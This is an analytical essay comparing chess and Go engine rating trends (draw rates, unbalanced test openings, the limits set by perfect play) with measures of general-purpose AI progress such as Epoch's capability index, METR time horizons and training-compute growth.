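If A wins three-quarters of the decisive games instead of all of them, the rating gap is 3.5 points. Winning three-quarters of the games in a match without draws would give a gap of 191 points.

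For a draw rate D, the largest gap that a match can show is

400 × log₁₀((2 − D) / D)

This comes to 191 points when half the games are draws, 35 points at 90% and 7 points at 98%.

The same thing happens to an engine's progress as it approaches perfect play. In a recent final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online event, games averaged 82 moves by each side, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). In games of that length, an engine that makes a losing mistake once in every 1,000 of its moves would lose about 8% of the time to a perfect opponent and draw the rest, which would put it only 27 points below perfection. Halving its mistakes would raise its rating by 13 points, and halving them again would add 7. Its rating would hardly change even though its accuracy improved by the same proportion each time.

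In the same forum thread, John Kominek explains the upper limit on ratings much as Blass does. Chess games are short, so once a pair of engines makes about one mistake per 1,000 moves, most of their games are draws. If games lasted a million moves, even very accurate engines would make some mistakes in each one, and there would be room for many more levels of strength above today's.

The ratio of wins to losses can show a clear improvement even when the rating difference looks negligible. Suppose engines A and B play 1,000 games, draw 980, and A wins the other 20. The rating gap is only 7 points, but if the engines were equally strong, A would win all 20 decisive games in about one in a million such matches.

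### Openings that produce decisive games

Testers can also reduce draws by starting games from positions that favour one side. The two engines play each opening twice, once with each colour, so neither benefits overall. If White begins close to the boundary between a draw and a win, a small mistake by either side can change the result. The stronger engine can then win as White and draw as Black, winning the pair 1½ to ½.

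*Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* describes how Pohl built such a set. He took the first six or eight moves of games between people rated at least 2200, had the engine KomodoDragon evaluate the resulting positions, and kept those where White had a clear advantage. He then had Stockfish 16 play Torch 1, another strong engine, from different sets of openings. Each row below covers 1,000 games at 3 minutes plus 1 second a move. White's advantage is KomodoDragon's estimate in pawns.

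| White's advantage | Draws | Stockfish wins | Stockfish losses | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, first set | 91.6% | 64 | 20 | 15 |
| Balanced, second set | 91.1% | 78 | 11 | 24 |
| 0.85–0.94 | 56.9% | 335 | 96 | 85 |
| 0.95–1.04 | 42.6% | 415 | 159 | 92 |
| 1.05–1.14 | 32.9% | 430 | 241 | 67 |

The engines are the same in every row, but the gap between them ranges from 15 points to 92. Unbalanced openings widen the gap proportionally more than the margin of error, which is about 6 points on the first gap and 14 on the third, so the difference between the engines is much easier to distinguish from noise. A tester using balanced openings would need roughly three to six times as many games to be equally sure which engine is better.

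If White's advantage is too large, the gap shrinks again, because each engine wins with White and the pair ends 1–1. Pohl recommends a draw rate of 45% to 60% for this reason. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion on the Stockfish project's site, a user reported a match in which one copy of Stockfish searched twice as many nodes as the other. The stronger copy won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122. The user concluded that about a quarter of the 500 openings were too lopsided for even a doubled search to make a difference.

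The Stockfish project now uses unbalanced openings to test proposed changes. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl expected the switch to lower the draw rate in these tests from around 90% to around 50%. According to the proposal for the switch, it would also slightly favour improvements that help in sharp positions. Some of Stockfish's later gains on rating lists that use similar openings may therefore come from better play in sharp positions.

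TCEC's organisers also choose the openings for its 100-game final, and the engines have almost no freedom to avoid them. The table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* shows 81 draws in the 2019 final of Season 16, 47 in Season 27 and 36 in Season 29, which ended in April 2026. The engines surely didn't become more error-prone over those years, so the likely explanation is more demanding openings. The draw rate in these finals therefore doesn't measure how close engines are to perfect play.

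Rating gaps from different groups are hard to compare for the same reason. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the Season 29 final, a lead of 63 points with a margin of about 55 either way over 100 games. In July 2026, slightly different versions of the two engines were 6 points apart on CCRL's list for Chess 324, a set of shuffled starting positions. Stockfish 18's lead over Stockfish 17 also varies, from 3 points in SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's list with 73% draws, to 29 on Pohl's list of long games from unbalanced openings and up to 46 in the Stockfish project's own tests.

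Larry Kaufman, who co-develops the engine Komodo, warned in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that if some of a group's testers used unbalanced openings and others used normal ones, the rating differences would mostly reflect how many games of each type an engine had played.

### Estimates of the rating of perfect play

A perfect player would still draw some games against strong engines, so its rating would be a finite distance above theirs. This upper limit would exist even if White could always force a win, because two perfect players would each win with White and score equally.

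It is much less clear where the limit lies. Laskos extrapolated from extra computing power and got 4870 for one engine and 3700 to 3800 for another. Kominek played five versions of Stockfish at successive doublings of the node count and rated them on a scale tied to one of CCRL's lists. He sees a limit very close to 4000 with Chess 324 positions and thinks 4500 may be reasonable with unbalanced openings. He expects a lower limit on CCRL's own list because it uses balanced openings. A perfect player's rating would therefore depend on which positions the testers chose.

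Frederic Friedel, co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) that no human or machine will ever exceed an Elo rating of about 4000. He reasons that chess is a draw with perfect play, and that a player who calculates deeply enough can always force a draw. He estimates that this happens at around 4000, where a player can no longer win any games against an opponent of similar strength.

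His argument gives a reason for a limit, but not for setting it at 4000. Most of the article is ChatGPT's answers to his questions, including its guesses at his reasoning. The article doesn't include a calculation of the figure or specify which rating list it applies to. CCRL (2026) already had Stockfish 18 at 4103 in February on its list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting position. Chessdom's *New record* put Stockfish at 3707 on TCEC's list in spring 2025. Neither rating contradicts Friedel's limit, since he seems to mean ordinary chess on something like the human scale.

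Around 2010, a reader who later commented on the article estimated the limit at about 3800 by extrapolating how the share of draws rose with longer games and stronger engines. The reader now thinks 3700 may be closer. This approach at least uses data, but draw rates depend heavily on the openings, so the estimate applies only to the kind of games it was based on.

Perfect play may not correspond to a single rating. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is perfect, including moves that make the opponent's task easy. An engine that makes occasional mistakes but sets difficult problems could beat weaker opponents more often than a perfect player that sets easy ones, and so have a higher rating. In 2020 AI Impacts wrote that it knew of no particular upper bound to chess performance. There is now more reason to think ratings are approaching an upper bound, but estimates of that bound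 are still hundreds of points apart.

### Go, and opponents outside the pool

Draws are rare in Go because White receives extra points for moving second, usually including a half point that prevents ties. Go games also last longer than chess games, so there are more chances for a decisive mistake. When AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, the score corresponded to a lead of 363 rating points. In AlphaZero's first chess match against Stockfish, 72 draws limited its lead to 100 points.

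Go ratings still have an upper limit. With no draws, two perfect players would each win every game they played with the colour favoured by the extra points given to White, so a match with alternating colours would end level. But a much stronger program can still earn a much higher rating until programs are good enough to win nearly every game with the favoured colour.

Go ratings have a different problem. They reflect a program's results only against the opponents it has played. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three defences, and newly trained attackers overcame all of them.

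No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A 97% score puts the attacker about 600 points above KataGo. Amateurs who beat the attacker should then be stronger still, but KataGo would easily beat them. Ordinary rating games never expose the weakness because the usual opponents don't play that way. If KataGo's developers removed the weakness, the program would be better in an important respect, but its rating might not change.

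### Is the flattening since 2020 real?

The flat stretch on the SSDF list falls almost exactly between Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, and Stockfish 16, released in June 2023. Computer Chess Index (2026) tested both versions from balanced openings at three speeds. The table shows these results beside the ratings on Sandin's final SSDF list.

| Test | Time for each player | Gain from Stockfish 12 to 16 |
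|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index | 8 seconds plus 0.08 a move | 189 |
| Computer Chess Index | 60 seconds plus 0.6 a move | 119 |
| Computer Chess Index | 144 seconds plus 1.12 a move | 91 |
| SSDF | 2 hours for 40 moves | 35 |

The gain shrinks as the games get slower. More draws would produce this pattern, because engines make fewer mistakes when they have longer to think. The last row is less reliable than the others because the SSDF used different hardware, opponents and opening books. Its figure also has a margin of error of about 55 points either way, so the gain could be anywhere from −20 to 90.

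Tests that leave more room for decisive games show continued improvement. *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)* (Pohl, 2026) gives each side 30 minutes plus 5 seconds a move and uses openings that favour White so strongly that Black won only 41 of 39,000 games. On this list, Stockfish 19 is 94 points above Stockfish 16, a gain of about 30 points a year. On TCEC's list, the Stockfish of spring 2025 was 185 points above Stockfish 13, released in February 2021. That gain of about 45 points a year is close to the old SSDF rate.

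Results from pairs of games also show improvement. According to the project's announcements, Stockfish 18 won four times as many pairs as it lost against version 17, and Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many as it lost against version 18. These figures probably overstate the improvement against other engines, because self-tests exaggerate rating gains and the project develops Stockfish on unbalanced openings. But the use of unbalanced openings in development can't fully explain the gains from balanced openings at Computer Chess Index. Stockfish 17 also needs only a sixth of the thinking time to match Stockfish 14, which is evidence of improvement that doesn't depend on the size of an Elo point.

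Some of the flattening comes from unchanged hardware rather than draws. Earlier SSDF ratings jumped when the association bought faster computers, but it ran Stockfish on the same Ryzen processor from 2018 until the list ended. Replying to Sandin's announcement of the final list, Vincent Lejeune suggested a newer Ryzen that he said was about four times as fast, which is two doublings of computing power. At the 12 to 42 points per doubling measured for Stockfish 14, the upgrade might have added 24 to 84 points.

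The SSDF's flat line shows that better engines were gaining few extra points in slow games played from their own opening books, but it is poor evidence that engines stopped improving in 2020. Stockfish 16 drew its 40-game matches with Leela and Dragon Komodo 3.3 by 20–20. It beat Stockfish 8, from 2016, by 28–12, a lead of 147 points. Stockfish 16 leads Stockfish 8 by 312 points in Computer Chess Index's slowest games, which are still much faster than the SSDF's.

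## Whether general-purpose AI follows the same curve

A general-purpose model has no opponent to beat, so nobody can rate one exactly as the SSDF rated chess computers. The closest substitutes are Epoch AI's index, computed from many tests, the website Arena's ratings, based on public votes, and METR's estimate of how long a task a model can finish. METR is an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. All three measures use the same S-shaped curve as the Elo formula, so the shape of their trends can be compared with that of the game records, but comparisons of speed are much less reliable.

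### Ability minus difficulty

Researchers usually test AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. A benchmark stops being useful once every new model solves nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scores of models tested on several benchmarks show how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. The SSDF connected the chess computers of 1985 with those of 2023 in a similar way, through chains of shared opponents.

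Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D, just as a chess player is expected to score 50% against an equally rated opponent. The Elo formula has the same form, with the opponent's rating in place of D and a fixed slope of 0.00576 per point.

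The slope on the index varies by benchmark. WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index score of 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. One index point therefore equals about 14 Elo points on WeirdML and 36 on ARC-AGI, so no single factor converts index points to Elo points.

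*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, compares the method to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. It then sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. As with Elo, the zero is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

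The distances between scores are less certain than in chess. They depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same kind of curve, and many models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has 126.2 points, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. That interval is almost half as wide as the distance between the scale's two fixed points.

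### Votes and hours

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, looks most like a chess rating list. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits ratings to these votes with an Elo-type formula.

The rules of chess determine the winner, and they were the same in 1985 and 2023. Arena relies on visitors' votes, and the visitors, their requests and the pool of models all change over time. Visitors may prefer an answer for its style, and if they can't tell which of two expert answers is correct, a better model gains few extra votes, much as draws hide improvement in chess. Arena ratings are useful for comparing models available at the same time, but a trend over several years mixes progress in the models with changes in the voters.

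METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. The curve METR fits has the form

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and k sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks. If k is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon should complete a third of two-hour tasks.

In this formula, the logarithm of h corresponds to an Elo rating R, and h corresponds to playing strength, 10^(R/400). METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, so its chart is equivalent to a chart of Elo ratings. People usually call a straight line on METR's chart exponential growth and a straight line on a chess chart linear growth, although the mathematics is the same.

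In the METR figures that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 289 minutes. That is a 54-fold increase in 986 days, or a doubling every 171 days. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, ranging from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

The measured trend also depends on the tasks used. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Although the models hadn't changed, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR describes progress as 20% more rapid on the new tasks, but 20% is the reduction in doubling time, and the number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

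METR posts new results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that measurements can come long after a model's release and that it skips some models entirely. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models reached that level in spring 2026, so the chart can't reliably show whether the trend has continued since then.

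### A new slope or a single jump

The index has more recent data, and its trend changed in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The lines fit best with the break on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. With so few models, the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. A similar analysis of METR's horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

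Because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, this analysis could find a new slope but not a jump. Epoch AI's later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed both. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each curve mainly by how well it predicted the next six months. For three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

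The lines that Epoch AI fitted to its September 2026 data rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the lines stood at 137.3 and 132.6, so the jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. By September 2026 the reasoning line was 20 points above an extension of the line for other models. The jump accounts for about a quarter of that lead and the steeper slope for the rest.

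A jump would also explain why the first analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. That analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could only approximate a sudden rise by bending early. The two separate lines cross in about February 2024 when extended backwards.

The scores of individual models also suggest that the change in slope has lasted. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 points in December 2024, after the initial burst, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of 13.4 points a year. If progress had returned to its old rate after o1, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 152.

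The change on the index looks more like Go after 2006 than like AlphaGo's arrival in 2015. Monte Carlo tree search set off years of faster progress, whereas AlphaGo immediately took a lead of four or five ranks. But AlphaGo's successors also improved very quickly for the next two years, so its new method brought both a jump and faster progress, as happened on the index.

The acceleration may not be general. Epoch AI points out that the three measures showing it consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, shows no acceleration. That test allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, which may not match what developers have been training for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to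 detect.

Some of the increase could come from the choice of tests. If benchmark designers responded to reasoning models by writing many tests of reasoning, the index would give more weight to the skills that were improving fastest. The three measures would then share a bias, and none could be used to confirm the others. When METR changed its tasks, the slope of its trend changed by about a quarter. A change of that size is too small to explain an increase from 6 points a year to 14, but the effect on the index may be a different size.

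### Felten's argument from the straight line

The mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Ed Felten, a computer scientist who wrote about chess ratings for Princeton's CITP, uses the chess record to challenge this argument. Computing power grew exponentially, and by Felten's account so did the performance of the algorithms, but ratings rose only in a straight line. The ability to design machines might also improve only linearly.

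He puts the idea into an equation. Let I be the intelligence of the machines doing the design work, and suppose that their rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of I:

dI/dt = k log I

Intelligence then grows roughly as t log t, only slightly faster than a straight line. If the rate of improvement were proportional to intelligence itself, growth would be exponential. Felten finds it plausible that machine design works like chess, though he doesn't claim to know that it does. He thinks the possibility is enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

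Readers objected that a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Felten accepts this in his reply, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (CITP, 2018), where he calls the alternative scale "ExpElo" and notes that changing the scale can turn any straight line into an exponential curve, or the reverse. He still considers Elo the natural measure of chess skill, because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

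That defence shows that Elo is a convenient way to sort chess players, but not that each 200-point step adds the same amount to anything outside chess, such as the ability to design a computer. One reader argued that the only real information is the order of the players. Felten agreed that this was arguably right for chess, but thought other tasks had a clearer measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Even there, the trend depends on the scale used. If errors fall from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, progress is steady when counted in halvings and slowing when counted in percentage points.

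The choice of scale can reverse Felten's conclusion. As a rough illustration, suppose that the rate of improvement follows a power law like the one for odds in chess, with an exponent of about 0.6:

dI/dt = k I^0.6

Intelligence then grows as t^2.5, much faster than t log t but slower than an exponential. With an exponent of 1.3, the figure Jones found for training compute in Hex, intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. Neither result is a forecast, because nobody has shown that the odds of winning a board game are related to the rate of AI research. Whether improvement accelerates without limit depends on how much better research gets as the machines improve, and chess ratings don't measure that on any scale.

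The table compares the records. Its last column converts each pace into yearly growth on the multiplying scale, using the ratio of successes to failures for the index and 230 Elo points per rank for Go.

| Record | Period | Pace | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, top of the SSDF list | 1985–2007 | 50 Elo points a year | 1.3 times the odds |
| Go, wins against professionals | 2008–2014 | 0.8 ranks a year | 2.9 times the odds |
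| ECI, reasoning models | From September 2024 | 14 points a year | 3 times on WeirdML, 19 times on ARC-AGI |
| METR's time horizon | From 2023 | Doubling every 131 days | 7 times the task length |

The records have similar shapes, each close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an exponential curve on a linear one. Their speeds are harder to compare because the two figures for the index differ sixfold depending on the benchmark.

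The choice of scale affects how large an advance appears. Claude Opus 4.1 had a time horizon of 114 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes less than four months later. Measured in minutes, that step was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.1, but it was 1.3 doublings, compared with 4.4 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.1. The comparison in minutes seems wrong to most people, which supports Felten's preference for the logarithmic scale, but intuition about the size of a step is weak evidence.

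Part of Felten's argument doesn't depend on the scale. He points out that exponential growth isn't an explosion, using the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. In a runaway process, the growth rate itself would keep rising, so the line on a logarithmic chart would keep bending upwards. The SSDF ratings showed no such pattern in the two decades to 2007. The index bent upwards in 2024, but the reasoning models since then fit a straight line. Epoch AI adds in its April report that several accelerating curves also predict the data well, so a further bend can't be ruled out.

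The chess record isn't a direct test of Good's idea, because chess engines didn't design their successors. Self-play training is the closest either game has come to this, and its gains came quickly at first and then levelled off.

### How long the trends last

The SSDF's top rating rose at roughly the same average rate for more than twenty years, through several changes of hardware and leading program. The index in its standard form goes back only to 2023, and it has had its current slope for two years.

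Two years of chess ratings would have predicted later ratings poorly. The top SSDF rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3238 at the end of 2008, a gain of 168 points a year. Extending that line would have predicted a rating of about 3910 by the end of 2012, but the actual rating was 3221. The index has more data behind it, since 13 record-setting models define its present slope, whereas the SSDF series has one leader a year. But more models in the same two years can't show what happens when developers have used up the easiest gains from a new method.

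So far the trend has continued. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, projects a score of 165.8 for mid-September. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index at that point with 166. This was an easy test, since it came only three months after the last model in the fit and the 90% interval ran from 162.5 to 171.5. The projection for the start of 2027 is 170, with an interval from 166 to 176.

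The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The faster growth came as developers put more computing power into reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can multiply that share of spending by 50 while raising the whole budget by only about half. Once it takes up half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The index showed no slowdown by September 2026, and METR's tasks are too short to settle the matter.

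Progress in computer Go sped up temporarily, then slowed again after 2013 until neural networks restarted it. In chess, the average pace held because better programs happened to offset the shrinking gains from hardware. The two games alone give forecasters one example of a temporary speed-up and one of a steady pace.

Chess also has a ceiling at perfect play. Felten wrote in January 2018 that ratings would probably flatten within a few years. He relied on Ken Regan, who studies errors in chess games and had estimated that a perfect player would be rated around 3600. Felten put the best programs at 3400 to 3500 and their progress at 50 points a year. The SSDF's flat years after 2020, just below 3600, fit that forecast well, but Stockfish's continued gains on tests with more decisive games do not.

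General-purpose models have no known equivalent of perfect play. Each benchmark has a maximum of 100%, but Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks, much as chess testers switched to unbalanced openings. The index can keep rising as long as people write tests that the best models only partly solve. If it flattens, someone will have to check whether the models stopped improving or the tests were no longer hard enough. The SSDF's last years present the same problem.

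### How often jumps happen

Two games are far too few to estimate how often a technology jumps. If Go counts as a jump of at least ten years of progress and chess does not, the 95% range for the frequency of such jumps runs from about 1% to 99%. Go doesn't clearly count, since AlphaGo's lead equals ten years of progress only when measured against the slow years before it. Researchers also pay attention to Go because AlphaGo was a surprise, so Go isn't a random example.

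*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, reports that jumps of more than about ten years of progress seem to be rare in technology generally. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) The researchers had verified around five such jumps and knew of several other likely cases, but they hadn't finished the survey. "Rare" is therefore a judgement rather than a measured rate, which would also require the number of trends examined.

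The result also depends on what counts as a trend. AI Impacts leaves out cases where a measure rises from zero, because the first example of any new product would otherwise count as an infinite jump. It treats AlphaZero similarly. One system that learned several games might have been a large advance in general game playing, but AI Impacts asks whether anyone had seriously tried to improve that measure before. If few people had, a sudden gain is weak evidence about measures that many companies are competing to raise.

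AI Impacts considers several reasons why AGI might be an exception. One is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so that finding it would bring most of the progress at once. AI Impacts answers that many simple discoveries have not caused large jumps. Another is that a system can replace a person only when its weakest skill is good enough, by which time its other skills may be far better than human. A self-driving car that is safe in all conditions, for example, might be much better than any driver at noticing cyclists. But new technologies often replace old ones this way, so large jumps would be common if this pattern regularly caused them. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments convincing but calls the question open.

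The ten-year standard is also a poor fit for a field that moves this fast. At the index's present rate, ten years of progress is 140 points, while GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are 40 points apart. AI Impacts' base rate doesn't cover smaller jumps, which could also matter a great deal. A jump of 14 points, or one year's progress, would raise a model's expected score on a benchmark like ARC-AGI from 50% to 95%.

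## Whether general-purpose AI depends on the same inputs

General-purpose models depend on computing power, methods and data, as chess and Go programs did. But AI developers increase computing power much faster than chess programmers did, mostly by spending more. Also, unlike a game, much of the work people want from these models has no exact result.

### Computing power and money

Chess programs used about 38% more computing power each year from 1957 to 2019, and according to Thompson and colleagues the total increase was about 10⁸-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) puts the growth in training compute for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. These rates equal 0.14 and 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, so training compute grows by about the same factor in one year as chess computing power did in five. At the faster rate, the 10⁸-fold increase that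 took chess 62 years would take a little over eleven.

The chess figure counts positions examined per second during play, while the AI figure is the total computation in a training run, which also grows when the run lasts longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Without that lengthening, training compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, that is still about four times the chess rate.

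Chess programmers could rely on cheaper chips for this growth in computing power. Computing power doubled about every two years as chips improved, according to *Q&A*, an interview with Thompson (Zewe, 2022). That is 41% a year, slightly faster than the growth in computing power used by chess programs. A few projects such as Deep Blue bought far more computing power than their rivals, but the long-run trend didn't require budgets to keep rising.

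AI chips have improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Training costs have risen much faster, by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the two together account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute. About three-quarters of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from spending. If spending stopped rising, training compute would grow only slightly faster than computing power did in chess.

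| Case | Growth per year | Years for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute since 2020 | 5 times | 1.4 |
| The same, if runs stop getting longer | 3.6 times | 1.8 |
| Training compute grows as fast as chip sales | 2.5 times | 2.5 |
| Spending stays constant | 1.49 times | 5.8 |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 1.38 times | 7.1 |

Training time may be the first input to stop growing. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Developers could respond by using more chips at once, but the extra chips would cost money.

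Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If OpenAI tripled its budget every year, it would spend $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than the whole industry's current capital spending on AI, which Epoch AI reports is approaching $1 trillion a year. Compute budgets and capital spending are different measures, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI can't keep tripling its budget for many more years unless the industry also grows enormously.

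The leading laboratories have expanded faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. The computing power of new chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, down from about 6 times in 2023. A laboratory growing 5 times a year would double its share of new chips annually. If it started with 5%, it would need all of them in a little over four years.

The growth of the largest data centres also suggests a slowdown. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of about 2.2 times a year. Companies can train a model across several sites, so the size of a single site isn't a firm limit. Epoch AI thinks the current trends will probably continue through 2030.

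AI developers can use revenue from better models to buy more chips, a source of growth that chess programmers lacked. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that AI laboratories' revenue grows about threefold a year, but add that outside investors still pay for most of their spending. Local opposition could slow the construction of data centres. In the United States it has stopped $85 billion of projects in three years, which is less than a tenth of what the industry now invests in a single year.

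The effect of slower growth in training compute depends on how much compute improves models. Cunningham and colleagues compare models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their slope implies that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add 10.5 points a year, three-quarters of the index's present rise of 14. If spending stayed constant, compute would add only 2.6 points a year.

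This estimate may have the same weakness as the chess regression, because newer models use better methods as well as more computing power. If better methods also cut the training compute needed for a given score by two-thirds each year, they would add another 7 points. The total would be more than 17 points a year, well above the actual rise, so at least one of these figures is probably too high. Training compute is also only loosely related to the capability of individual models. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

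### Longer reasoning

Language models can also use more search compute (or test-time compute). Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. There is normally no count of positions examined, as there is for a chess engine, but one can still compare how well the model plays at different settings.

A private rating list, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, gives ratings and the average cost per game at several settings. The table uses a copy from November 2026. The margins are 95% ranges calculated from the list's measure of uncertainty.

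| Model and change of setting | Increase in cost | Rating gain | Margin | Gain per doubling of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, medium to high | 8.4 times | 1,340 | ±207 | 437 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low to medium | 10.1 times | 1,217 | ±242 | 365 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low to medium | 2.0 times | 282 | ±273 | 285 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium to high | 3.5 times | 141 | ±235 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium to high | 1.9 times | −111 | ±322 | −117 |
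| GPT-5.5, low to extra high | 8.3 times | −22 | ±178 | −7 |

The first three gains per doubling roughly match or exceed those of Houdini 3 at its smallest searches. The last three are too small to distinguish from zero. Gemini 3 Flash appears in both groups, which fits the diminishing returns found in engines, but GPT-5.5 gained nothing even though it was still a weak player. Extra reasoning apparently helps only if the model can use it to find better moves.

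Cost is a rough measure of computation, and the list gives only minimum costs for the two GPT models. Some of the large gains also come from making legal moves more often. A model that makes an illegal move may try again, but a second illegal move loses the game. Gemini 3 Pro's first attempt was legal 95.2% of the time at medium effort and 99.7% at high effort.

Outside chess, Epoch AI found that reasoning models were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Cunningham and colleagues use older estimates in which gaining one index point takes 16% to 35% more computation during use. On those figures, ten times as much computation during use adds 8 to 15 index points, compared with about 15 for ten times as much training computation. Jones found a similar relation in Hex. The estimates for language models combine two studies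 of different tasks and older models, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

Developers can also add the kind of search that game programs use. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model guided a Monte Carlo tree search, or wrote out a search tree itself, and reached grandmaster level in chess. The model's search budget was closer to a human player's than to an ordinary engine's.

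### Better methods

Researchers measure software gains in AI by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If that amount halves, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026). Some cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The last column shows software's share of the combined growth, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year.

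| Estimate | Covers | Efficiency growth per year | Software share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models | Pretraining | 1.5 times | 20% |
| Gundlach, largest models | Pretraining | 2.5 times | 36% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 41% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training | 3.5 times | 44% |
| Ho | All training | 10 times | 59% |

Stockfish's efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.55 a year, and only the lowest estimate for AI is that slow. Most estimates of software's share of progress in AI are similar to those from the chess experiments, which ranged from a third to three-quarters. Software probably matters about as much in AI as it did in chess, but both ranges are too wide to show which field depends on it more.

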